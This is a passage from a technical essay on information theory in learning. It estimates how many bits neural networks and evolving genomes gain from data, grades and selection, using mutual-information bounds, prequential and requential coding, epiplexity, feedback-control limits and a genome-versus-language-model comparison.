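about the data. If the weight varies ten times as widely as the noise, this is 3.3 bits, and halving the width of the noise adds about one more. The result is finite, but it depends on the chosen noise. A reasonable choice is the largest amount that leaves the model's predictions about as good as before. Some training methods add noise anyway. One is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which perturbs the weights at random on every step.

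Finite precision also makes the quantity finite. If n weights take b bits each, then

I(S;W) ≤ H(W) ≤ nb

Storing 70 billion weights at 16 bits each limits I(S;W), the mutual information between the training data S and the weights W, to 1.1 trillion bits. Limiting precision is less helpful than adding noise, because deterministic training still makes I(S;W) equal to the full entropy of the stored weights, including final digits that depend on the data but hardly affect any prediction.

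Mutual information is nevertheless useful for limiting overfitting, which is the tendency of a model to do better on its training examples than on new ones. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved a bound on the average difference between the two losses:

|average difference| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n)

Here n is the number of independent training examples, I(S;W) is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and σ now describes how widely the loss varies between examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, σ can be ½. If a classifier draws 1,000 bits from 50,000 images, its average error rate on new images is at most 8.3 percentage points higher than on the training images. At 2.9 bits per image, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer limits the gap.

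In this theorem, less information is better, which seems odd for a measure of learning. The explanation is that the theorem holds the source of the examples fixed. Let θ be the source, such as the language of a text. Since the source affects the weights only through the data,

I(S;W) = I(θ;W) + I(S;W|θ)

The first term is the information the weights carry about the source, and the second is the information they carry about the particular sample. If the source is fixed, the first term is zero, just as a string has no transmitted information when every world has the same target. For example, suppose a model would learn perfect English and nothing else from any large sample of English. Its weights would have no mutual information with its sample if the text could only have been in English, but they would have some if the text might equally have been in Finnish.

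Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, bounded generalization error using the information that the trained weights carry about each example separately, instead of about the whole dataset. The information about one example can be small even when the total is infinite. For example, if a weight is the exact average of 100 independent draws from a bell curve, it carries infinitely many bits about the 100 draws together, but only about 0.007 bits about any one of them.

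### Prequential coding

Prequential coding estimates mutual information from the loss curve of one pretraining run, because calculating it directly would require an infeasible number of runs, each on a different version of the internet. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the model's predictions, which takes as many bits as the batch's surprisal. Both then train on that batch identically, and the sender encodes the next batch with the improved model. By the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The total length of the message is the area under the training loss curve.

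Most of that message describes the text. To estimate the part that describes the model, researchers subtract the number of bits the same text would take with the finished model:

bits learned ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_t(X_t) − log₂ 1/P_T(X_t)]

P_t is the model just before it trains on batch X_t, and P_T is the finished model. The estimate is the area between the loss curve and a flat line at the final loss.

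Coin tosses show how this estimate separates the amount learned from the amount of new information in the data. Suppose a learner predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). If 1,000 tosses give 500 heads, encoding them takes about 1,004.7 bits during learning and 1,000 with the final prediction, so the estimate is 4.7 bits. If all 1,000 tosses are heads, encoding them takes about 10 bits during learning and 1.4 with the final prediction, so the estimate is 8.5 bits. The all-heads sequence contains about a hundredth as much new information, but the learner learns nearly twice as much from it.

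If an ideal learner's starting beliefs match how often each source occurs, and the gap is measured against the true source instead of the final model, the average gap equals the mutual information between the data and the source. Neural networks learn less efficiently, so their losses stay high for longer and the gap tends to be larger.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain why the estimate is not a proper bound for a network. Each of the two code lengths is an upper limit on the shortest possible description, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give an upper or lower limit. The method also requires text that the model has not yet trained on, since the loss on repeated text can fall just because the model has memorized it.

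### A worked example from Chinchilla

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted one to more than 400 language models and used their findings to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With N parameters and D tokens, the law is

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. If the law also describes the loss partway through a run, the loss after u tokens is a constant plus B/u^β. The constant cancels when one subtracts the final loss, and the area above the final loss is

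∫₀ᴰ (B/u^β − B/D^β) du = B·D^(1−β)/(1−β) − B·D^(1−β) = B·D^(1−β)·β/(1−β) nats

The original values of B and β were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the law. It found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding in the original paper had made the fit worse. The original values implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was the best use of computation, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. The corrected fit gives about 20, with B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

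For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected values give about 6.1 × 10¹⁰ nats, or 8.8 × 10¹⁰ bits. That is 11 GB, or 1.25 bits per parameter. The table compares this with the other two amounts. It counts 16 bits for each training token and calculates the losses from the corrected law.

| | Total bits | Per token | Per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to the model | 22 trillion | 16 | 320 |
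| News to the model | 4.1 trillion | 2.9 | 58 |
| Learned, by the prequential estimate | 0.088 trillion | 0.06 | 1.25 |

By this estimate, the model learned only about 2% of the information it had failed to predict during training. Nearly all the rest remained unpredictable to the model after training. The amount learned per token also falls during training. Each of the last tokens adds about 0.04 bits, and doubling the amount of text raises the total learned by only 55%.

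The calculation describes one team's text and training methods in 2022, so its result may not hold for others. It also extrapolates, because the runs used to fit the law covered 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value, although errors in B and β partly offset each other. The original, faulty fit would give 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 1.25. The law also describes finished runs of different lengths. Training normally reduces the step size towards the end, so the loss partway through a long run is usually higher than in a finished run on the same amount of text. The true area is therefore probably larger.

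How researchers count parameters matters less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compared three ways of counting them for the original Chinchilla models, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter for all three.

A more serious problem is that the number of parameters cancels out of the formula. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the same text, the formula also gives 88 billion bits, or 88 bits for every 16-bit weight. Even with a more suitable 20 billion tokens, it gives such a model about 6 bits per parameter, more than the 3.5 or so that small models can memorize. So besides what the weights retain, the prequential gap includes inefficient learning and things that the model learned and later forgot.

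### Codes that charge only for what changes

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) developed a code that avoids much of this excess. A student model generates candidate batches of text, and a teacher model, usually one that is training on real data, picks one of them for the student to train on. The rule for picking makes the chosen batch statistically equivalent to text the teacher would have written. The receiver has the same student and random seed, so it can regenerate any candidate from its number, and the sender transmits only the chosen batch's number. Each choice takes about D(Q‖P) bits, where Q is the teacher's distribution over batches and P is the student's. If the two models agree, the choice takes almost no bits, however unpredictable the text is.

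In tests on text and images with models of 100 million parameters, this code used a tenth to a hundredth as many bits per token as the full prequential code. For language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, it used about 1 bit per parameter, and less as the models grew. The estimate from the corrected Chinchilla formula also falls with size at that ratio, but starts higher. Finzi and colleagues found that prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones, so 1.25 bits per parameter is probably too high for Chinchilla.

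The requential code has the advantage that the receiver could, in principle, rebuild the student from it. Finding the right candidates would take the sender impossibly long, so the researchers calculate the message's length without producing it. However, the code describes the student and only approximates the teacher. It also never gets shorter, even when the student forgets something, so its length too can exceed the information that the final weights retain.

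Among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning more from each example and so needing fewer bits from the teacher.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues use both kinds of code to estimate a quantity they call epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Among these programs, let P* be the one that minimizes

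|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random to the observer. In practice, trained networks stand in for the programs, and their code lengths stand in for |P|.

Pseudorandom numbers have little Kolmogorov complexity, but no fast program can predict them without the seed. When computing time is limited, they therefore have nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. Consistent with this, a network's loss never falls when it trains on them without repetition.

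The researchers also trained models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that update based on their own state and their two neighbours' states. The models had to predict a row 48 steps ahead. Under one rule the pattern was periodic, and the loss fell almost at once. Under another it looked random, and the loss did not fall at all. Under a third, which produces moving structures that collide, the loss kept falling slowly, and the epiplexity was much higher. Each rule takes 8 bits to specify, so the models trained on the third learned far more information than the rule contains.

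This makes epiplexity quite different from transmitted information, which computation on the data cannot increase. A network that masters chess by playing against itself receives almost no information from outside beyond the rules, yet a player with limited time needs a great deal of structure to play well. Epiplexity measures that structure as the information stored in the most economical model that the observer could run.

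Among natural data, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by records of chess games. Small images had the least, since over 99% of their information was unpredictable detail such as the exact values of pixels. The order of the data also affected how much structure models learned. Models that saw the final position of a chess game before its moves learned more than models that saw the moves first. After further training, the models that saw the position first were also better at judging positions, though not at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee useful learning, because the structure may have nothing to do with the task.

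*PRECOCIAL* (2026) tested this further by generating artificial training data with 26 programs and estimating the epiplexity of each program's output with the prequential method. Models that trained first on data with more epiplexity generally predicted ordinary text better after a short period of further training (epiplexity had a rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity, which is lower for better predictions). The final loss on the artificial data, which estimates its time-bounded entropy, barely predicted this performance. But epiplexity was worse at ranking similar programs. In two of three automated searches for better programs, an intermediate program had more epiplexity than the final one, although the final one led to better predictions.

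Researchers have also started to use the measure to choose data during training. The original estimate uses the final loss, which is unknown until the run ends, so *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the current loss instead. The method can then favour the data that seem to be adding the most structure at that moment.

### One bit per grade

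For outcome-based reinforcement learning, let A be the model's attempt, R its pass-or-fail grade and E the outside facts that determine the grade, such as the correct answer. The model wrote the attempt itself, so only the grade brings news of E, and

I(E;R|A) ≤ H(R) = p log₂(1/p) + (1−p) log₂(1/(1−p)) ≤ 1 bit

where p is the success rate. The limit is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 bits at 0.1%. A single success at 0.1% does carry 10 bits, but 999 of every 1,000 attempts are failures that carry about 0.0014 bits each. By the same formula, k attempts bring at most k bits.

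The update after an attempt changes billions of weights, but it doesn't exceed the one-bit limit, because everything in it apart from the grade comes from the model's own weights and the random choices in its attempt. The limit applies only to grades, however. If the model reads a file or a web page during the attempt, the update also depends on that material, and the weights can pick up more than one bit about the world.

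The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative based its estimates of attempt length on published examples. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per competition mathematics problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. For software and research tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the Initiative guessed a million tokens of output. Pretraining, at about 3 bits per token, then yields 30,000 times as much information per token as training on the shorter attempts, and 3 million times as much as training on the longer ones.

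Those 3 bits are new information, most of which doesn't stay in the weights. At 3.5 bits per parameter, GPT-4 could hold only about 0.35 bits per training token. In support of the 3-bit figure, the Initiative divided GPT-4's estimated file size, about 30 trillion bits, by its 10 trillion training tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token. The agreement is a coincidence, because the file is much larger than the model's capacity. At the 0.04 bits that each of Chinchilla's last tokens added, pretraining's advantage over a 10,000-token attempt shrinks from 30,000-fold to about 400-fold. Even that ratio compares an estimate of what pretraining teaches with an upper limit on what the attempt teaches, because a model may not learn all the information in a grade.

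Partial credit could raise the ceiling, since a 32-bit score could carry up to 32 bits, although the Initiative doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. It also suggests that the shortage of bits limits how many things reinforcement learning teaches more than how well it teaches them. DeepMind's early agents, for example, became superhuman at particular Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. The Initiative's suggestion is plausible, but the bit count doesn't establish it, since a single habit can help with many tasks or only one.

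### The dispute over bits per sample

A second argument from 2025 considers how much information each sample provides, leaving aside what it takes to produce the sample. Suppose the correct answer is one token, and the model gives it probability p. Pretraining shows the model the answer, which provides log₂(1/p) bits. In reinforcement learning, the model tries an answer and learns only whether it was right, which on average provides the entropy of a pass-or-fail grade. On a chart of bits against p, pretraining provides far more when p is low, and reinforcement learning appears to provide more when p is above 50%.

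Critics pointed out that reinforcement learning can't provide more information than pretraining, because anyone who sees the correct answer also knows whether a guess was right. The error arose because the formula for pretraining gives the surprisal of one particular answer, while the formula for reinforcement learning averages over success and failure. A fair comparison averages both over every answer that might be correct. If the model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, seeing the correct one gives 1.49 bits on average, while guessing according to those probabilities and receiving a grade gives 0.91 bits. With only two possible answers, both methods give the same amount, since learning that one is wrong identifies the other.

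The correction strengthens the case against grades. For an untrained model that considers 100,000 tokens equally likely, the answer carries 16.6 bits and the grade carries about 0.0002 bits. The model would need around 300,000 guesses to have a 95% chance of being right at least once.

The second objection weakens the original argument more. That argument plotted success rates on a logarithmic scale, on the assumption that each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computation. On that scale, a model spends nearly all of its training at success rates where grades carry almost no information. Critics replied that the regularities found in practice apply more nearly to error rates. If going from 90% to 99% takes as much computation as going from 0% to 90%, much of the computation goes into the range near 100%. Grades carry few bits there too, but so do answers, because the model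 already assigns them high probability. How much of a real training run falls in the informative middle range therefore depends on the tasks, and developers can choose tasks to suit the model. Self-play does this automatically, because an opponent of equal strength keeps the success rate near 50%.

### Why a few bits can be enough

According to an explanation published in July 2026, reinforcement learning makes quick gains because it rewards only success. For anyone who cares about one task, most of the corrections in pretraining are noise, and this noise eventually hides the remaining useful corrections. Rewarding only success filters out most of it.

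A model usually improves less when it trains to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, than when it learns from grades. This suggests that the objective matters, but it is weaker evidence about how much information training draws from its data, because the model produced the attempts itself. Imitation involves thousands of corrections per attempt, but the only outside information in them is which attempts passed, so neither method can get more information than the grades contain.

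Choosing between a model's own attempts can also produce a large gain from little information. Let P be the distribution of a model's attempts at a task, p the probability that an attempt succeeds, and Q the distribution of attempts given that they succeed. The divergence D(Q‖P) is then exactly log₂(1/p) bits. For a model that succeeds one time in eight, that is 3 bits, even if each attempt runs to thousands of tokens. This divergence is also the selected information of a success, with the pretrained model as the baseline. It is small because pretraining has already made a correct attempt fairly likely.

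The 3 bits are for one task, and the total depends on how much the tasks have in common. If a model fails at a thousand problems because it never checks its arithmetic, one new habit could fix all the failures. Picking that habit out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits. Ten training steps with 1,000 attempts each could supply up to 10,000 bits, which would be enough even if most were wasted.

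Learning from grades works much worse when the facts have nothing in common. An institution's founding year, if it falls between 1500 and 2025, takes about 9 bits to specify, and one sentence of text can supply all of them. A grade on a random guess supplies about 0.02 bits, and the model would need more than 500 such guesses on average to get the year right once. It would then have to start again for the next institution.

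## When one count limits another

Pass-or-fail grades limit how much information a model can gain from its attempts. The amounts of stored, selected and transmitted information can also limit one another in a few ways. These limits follow from the definitions, so they apply to both genomes and networks, but each holds only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### Limits that follow from the definitions

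Transmitted information can't exceed stored information if storage means file size or capacity. As with weights of finite precision, a configuration X that takes up n bits has an entropy of at most n bits, so

I(E;X) ≤ H(X) ≤ n

Other measures of storage can be smaller than the transmitted information. In the 12-bit example, the string with eight useless digits copied from its world had 12 bits of transmitted information, but only 4 of its bits affected function. Compressed size can also fall below transmitted information if the recipient already has a related file. Someone with a reference genome can rebuild another human genome from 4 MB, but much of what the rebuilt genome reflects about human environments is already in the reference.

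Transmitted information is also limited by divergence from baseline. Let P₀ be the baseline and P_e the distribution of results that a process produces in environment e. Let P̄ be the average of these distributions, weighted by how likely each environment is. For any result x,

log₂[P_e(x)/P₀(x)] = log₂[P_e(x)/P̄(x)] + log₂[P̄(x)/P₀(x)]

because P̄(x) cancels. Averaging both sides over environments and results gives

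average D(P_e‖P₀) = I(E;X) + D(P̄‖P₀)

The last term reflects selection pressures that the environments share, such as those that eliminated four genotypes in every environment in McGee's simulation. It is never negative, so transmitted information is at most the average divergence. Any limit on how fast selection can increase divergence, such as the one Hledík and colleagues proved, therefore limits transmitted information too.

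This equation applies only when all environments share a single baseline. It doesn't apply when immigrants bring different neutral variants to cold and warm regions, because neutral evolution then produces different results in each region.

Divergence also has a minimum for any process that reliably succeeds. Suppose a draw from the baseline hits some target with probability p, and a process with results distributed as Q always hits it. Let P_T be the baseline restricted to hits and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. Every hit x then has P₀(x) = p·P_T(x), so

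D(Q‖P₀) = log₂(1/p) + D(Q‖P_T) ≥ log₂(1/p)

A random string matches the four-digit target with probability 1/16, so a process that always matches it has a divergence of at least 4 bits. The divergence is exactly 4 bits if the other eight digits stay random, and 12 bits if the process always produces the same string in a given world.

The minimum divergence is much lower for a process that sometimes misses. If it hits a one-in-a-million target half the time, its divergence can be as low as 9 bits, although every hit has about 20 bits of selected information. A process with no divergence will still hit the target occasionally by chance, so one high result is weak evidence of divergence. A high average is much stronger evidence. A random draw has at most a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of reaching k bits of selected information, so a process whose results average 20 bits must have a divergence of at least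 about 15 bits.

In general, neither selected nor transmitted information limits the other. The 12-bit string had 4 selected bits and no transmitted bits when every world had the same target. It had 4 transmitted bits and no selected bits when the process got every scored digit wrong. The two counts are equal in one special case, when the process produces every successful configuration in proportion to its baseline probability and the results from all environments together match the baseline. Both extra terms in the equations above are then zero, so transmitted information and divergence both equal log₂(1/p), the selected information of a result that just reaches the target.

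Peck and Waxman found a closer connection when they replaced mutual information with its Kolmogorov counterpart. This is the number of digits by which the shortest program that prints an organism's type shortens when it has access to the fitness landscape, the list of every possible type's fitness. With the list, a program can identify a very fit type by its rank, which takes about log₂ Q digits instead of log₂ Ω. The reduction is log₂(Ω/Q), the type's selected information. Peck and Waxman number the types at random, so almost no type has a shorter description, and they show that the two quantities are nearly always close when selected information is large enough. A large Kolmogorov quantity does not imply large selected information, because rank is also a short description of the least fit types. The connection holds even if only one landscape was ever possible, because the Kolmogorov quantity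 still compares programs with and without access to the list.

### How much one observed bit can unlock

An organism or a machine can also gather information while it acts. John Wentworth conjectured that a system can achieve at most one extra "bit of optimization" by observing one more bit of its environment.

In his simplest example, the environment contains a hidden bit O that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The system chooses a bit A, and the outcome Y is 0 if A and O match and 1 if they differ. If the system can't see O, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the system chooses. If it can see O, it can produce either outcome, so observing one bit gives it one bit of control.

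To state the conjecture precisely, Wentworth gave the system a goal G, a long string of fair coin tosses that is independent of O. The system chooses its action based on G and whatever it observes, and the action and O together determine the outcome Y. The bits of optimization are the largest possible value of I(G;Y), which is how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome. This is a form of transmitted information, with the goal in place of the environment. It measures how many different outcomes the system can bring about on demand.

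The conjecture turned out to be false. Suppose O is a 50-bit password, and an action consists of a guess at the password and a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message; otherwise it is 0. A system that can't see the password guesses right once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so it controls about a billionth of a bit on average. A system that sees it controls a million bits, and a longer message would make the gain from those 50 observed bits as large as one likes.

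A single bit can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose the action is a number with 1,001 binary digits, which becomes the outcome only if its last digit matches a hidden bit. A system that sees the hidden bit controls 1,000 bits, while one that has to guess it guesses correctly half the time and controls about 500. The gain from seeing the bit has no upper limit, because the number can be any length.

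There is still a limit relative to what the system could do blind. If the observation consists of k fair bits, a blind system can assume one particular value for them and act as if it had seen it. It will be right once in 2ᵏ attempts. It therefore keeps at least that fraction of an informed system's control, minus a small penalty because nobody who sees the outcome can be sure whether the guess was right. Writing C for the bits of control, this gives

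C(seeing) ≤ 2ᵏ·C(blind) + k + 1.44

So one observed bit can roughly double the control a system already has and add a bit or two more. If the blind system has no control, as in the coin-toss example, the original conjecture is nearly right.

The password example assumes that the system already has information about how the lock works, ignores the resources needed to send a million-bit message, and counts only the message region as the outcome. Some readers thought this was cheating. A stolen bank password gives a thief a lot of power, but only because the bank has built an account that opens to whoever has the password. One later analysis tried to include what the example leaves out by modeling the whole world as a tape of bits that changes by reversible rules, so that no information is lost. Locks still work on such a tape, but the rules of a lock, written out in full, take up more bits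 than the lock allows anyone to control, because every controlled bit needs several addresses on the tape. Regular rules can be compressed into a short loop, however, so a system may need very few bits to represent them.

### The limit on feedback control

An older result seems to contradict the password example. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, showed in 2000 that each bit a controller gathers about a system can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than control without observation. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a second proof and a more careful statement:

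ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X;C)

Here X is the state of the system before the controller acts, C is the state of the controller, and I(X;C) is how much information the controller has observed about X. ΔH_closed is the fall in the system's entropy when the controller acts on that information. ΔH_open^max is the largest fall that any one action could achieve without observation, from any starting distribution.

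The proof treats a controller that observes as a collection of controllers that don't. Given controller state c, the system has entropy H(X|c), and the controller applies one fixed action, which lowers the entropy by at most ΔH_open^max. Averaged over c, the final entropy is therefore at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open^max. The final entropy without conditioning on c is at least as large as this average. The total reduction from H(X) is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open^max, which equals I(X;C) + ΔH_open^max.

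Suppose the system is a single random bit, and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without seeing the bit, neither action reduces the bit's entropy. A controller that sees the bit can flip every 1 and leave every 0, which removes the whole bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it gains 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy, exactly the limit.

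In a chaotic system, small differences grow by a factor of 2^λ at each step, which adds λ bits of entropy. If λ is the smallest rate of growth that any of a controller's actions allows, the controller must gather at least λ bits per step through observation to stop uncertainty from growing and keep the system within a fixed range.

The bound covers a single action, but *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) cites an analogous result for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg have extended the bound from entropy to a broader class of cost functions.

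The password example is compatible with the bound because ΔH_open^max is the most entropy a blind controller can remove from any starting distribution. Suppose the correct password erases a million random bits. A blind controller removes almost no entropy on average, while one that has seen the 50-bit password removes a million bits. But a blind controller could also remove a million bits if the password were always the same, and ΔH_open^max includes that case. The bound is therefore 1,000,050 bits, which the controller that saw the password does not exceed. The phrase "at most one bit more than control without observation" is misleading if it is read as a comparison with blind control from the system's actual starting distribution.

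The bound is much tighter if every action is reversible, like flipping a bit. Blind actions can't lower entropy in that case, so ΔH_open^max is zero and each observed bit can lower entropy by at most one bit. A reversible lock can still clear a million random bits, but only by moving their randomness elsewhere, and the entropy of the whole system falls by at most 50 bits.

Even when both results apply, they concern different quantities. A controller that always erases the same million bits removes a lot of entropy, but Wentworth's measure is zero because the controller has no choice of outcome. Touchette and Lloyd's measure also does not depend on whether the final state is good.

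### Outcomes instead of configurations

The amount of selected information depends on whether one ranks configurations or the outcomes they cause. A 100-byte program can fill a million-bit memory with zeros. If the score is the number of zeros and the baseline treats all possible contents of the memory as equally likely, the outcome has a million bits of selected information, although the program stores only 800 bits.

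The result is very different if the baseline is what happens when the computer runs a random 800-bit program. The chance of drawing this exact program is 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰, and other programs may do just as well, so the outcome diverges from the baseline by at most 800 bits. In general, if the same rules turn configurations into outcomes in both the actual and baseline cases, the outcomes can't diverge by more than the configurations do, just as an organism's traits can't diverge from neutral evolution by more than its genotype does.

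One reader applied the rule to an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second. A player makes 36 million inputs in an hour, so any event the player can reliably cause in that time must already have had a probability of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000. Another reader replied that this assumes random key presses as the baseline. If the baseline is nobody playing, there is no such limit. Random key presses are a suitable baseline for asking how hard it is to find the right inputs by luck, but nobody playing is more suitable for asking what difference the player made.

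A short file can therefore have an enormous and improbable effect, but its length limits how many different effects its writer can choose from. In a fixed environment, 800 bits can specify at most 2⁸⁰⁰ different outcomes. Wentworth's measure is then at most 800 bits, provided that the goal can influence the outcome only through the file. Someone who can write only 800 bits could start a process that rearranges a whole planet, but could not specify where each grain of sand should go.

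### Large networks from small genomes

One example is the gap between genome and brain, which Anthony Zador's group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory calls a "genomic bottleneck". The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its genome has ample room to list every possible connection between them. The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that listing its connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, about a million times what they estimate the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the cortex instead of a list. Simple rules can easily produce a large grid of neurons, but it is less obvious that they can produce a network with a particular skill.

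To test this, the group used a small network as the genome of a larger one. Each neuron in the larger network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules that help determine which real neurons connect. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, and restarted the large network from that imperfect copy. After repeating this cycle many times, they tested the large network on its task with the weights the small network generated, before any further learning.

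The table includes a result on colour photographs from a preprint of the same title by Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues (2022). Both tasks have ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
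| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

At 322-fold compression, a small network with about 2,000 parameters generated about 600,000 starting weights. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled these weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had captured the weights' arrangement as well as their typical sizes. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the small network's file has about 64,000 bits. The starting weights can carry at most that much information about the training images, although their own file has about 19 million bits.

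These experiments show that a compact description of a skilled network can exist. They don't show that evolution would find one, since gradient descent trained both networks and the researchers did not intend either as a realistic model of development. The compact description can also be quite specific to one task. A network given starting weights for handwritten digits learned to recognize clothes somewhat more slowly than one given random weights.

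### Thirteen trained numbers

Fewer written bits can be enough if the network already has most of the skill. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, and trained it on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They froze all the original weights and changed each weight matrix W only by adding an adapter:

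W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers share. The best-known run used 13 of these numbers at 16 bits each, for a total of 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

With outcome-based reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers brought it to 95%, and training a single number added about 4 percentage points. The run with 13 numbers used three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, so the model received 90,000 grades. Whatever information those grades contained, the 13 numbers could keep at most 208 bits of it. (The researchers also chose the best of seven learning rates, which adds less than 3 bits.)

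Training the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions brought accuracy to only 83%, and training 120 numbers brought it to 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation wastes the little space available on details of the solutions that don't matter, which fits the view that grades filter out corrections irrelevant to the task. This is plausible, but the model did not write the solutions, and they acknowledge that training it to imitate its own outputs might work differently.

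Morris and colleagues think the model may already have had the necessary knowledge and only needed a change of style, such as writing longer answers. The 208 bits may therefore only have triggered abilities learned in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show that 208 bits are enough to specify mathematical reasoning. Other results in the paper support this explanation. Larger models need fewer trained numbers to get most of the benefit. Llama models, from Meta, need about ten times as many as Qwen models of similar size, possibly because Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining.

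The size of the gain also depends on the test conditions. In separate runs with harder training problems, training 13 numbers raised the same model's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.2% to 91.8%. Across six mathematics tests, it raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised the average to 55.2%. The researchers tested only mathematics, so other skills may need more trained numbers.

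The improvement from 76% to 91% also shows that selected information over outcomes can exceed stored information. Suppose the original model has a 76% chance of solving each new problem, independently of the others. Its chance of solving at least 91% of 1,000 problems is then about 1 in 2¹¹⁰, so that result has about 110 bits of selected information. For 10,000 problems, the result has about 1,100 bits, over five times the 208 bits in the update that lets the model score this well routinely. If the baseline instead draws the update's 13 numbers at random, with all 2²⁰⁸ settings equally likely, the trained setting has at most 208 bits of selected information, however many problems the test contains.

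## One lineage and one model, counted in each way

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 250,000 generations ago, or a little over six million years at 25 years per generation. K2-Horizon, a language model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, took 450,000 pretraining steps. Its weights are free to download, and its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), gives exact parameter and token counts. The figures here are for the largest of its six versions, which has 379 billion parameters and trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. This version is a mixture of experts, which means that most of its layers consist of many small subnetworks and each token passes through only a few. Each token therefore uses about 24 billion parameters.

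| | Human lineage since the split | K2-Horizon, pretraining | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 780 MB | 758 GB | Model, about 1,000 times |
| Functional or usable storage | 55 to 83 MB | 95 to 187 GB | Model, 1,100 to 3,400 times |
| Selected information | At most about 1 MB (baseline: mutation without selection; score: fitness) | At most 1.8 TB (baseline: random initial weights; score: loss) | Almost certainly model |
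| Transmitted information per step | 0.3 to 39 bits | 180,000 to 1.2 million bits | Model |
| Transmitted information in total | 9 kB to 1.2 MB | 10 to 70 GB | Model |
| Effort | About 10³³ operations in brains, give or take a factor of 100 | 2 × 10²⁴ operations | Lineage |

### Storage

The human genome takes 780 MB at 2 bits per base pair, and K2-Horizon's 379 billion parameters take 758 GB at 16 bits each.

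Between 220 and 332 million base pairs of the genome appear to affect function, which gives 55 to 83 MB. The closest measure for the network is capacity. Experiments with long training found that whole networks stored 2 to 3.95 bits per parameter when trained on facts or random tokens, which would give K2-Horizon 95 to 187 GB. This is a large extrapolation, because the models that Morris and colleagues trained on random tokens had at most about 20 million parameters, and every token used all of them. But even if only the 24 billion parameters that a token uses in K2-Horizon counted towards capacity, at 2 bits each, the network could hold about 6 GB, about 70 times the highest figure for the genome.

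### What the lineage could have gained

At 1 bit per generation, selection would have added 250,000 bits since the split, or 31 kB. Kimura's rate of 0.29 bits per generation gives 9 kB, and both amounts are tiny fractions of the functional genome.

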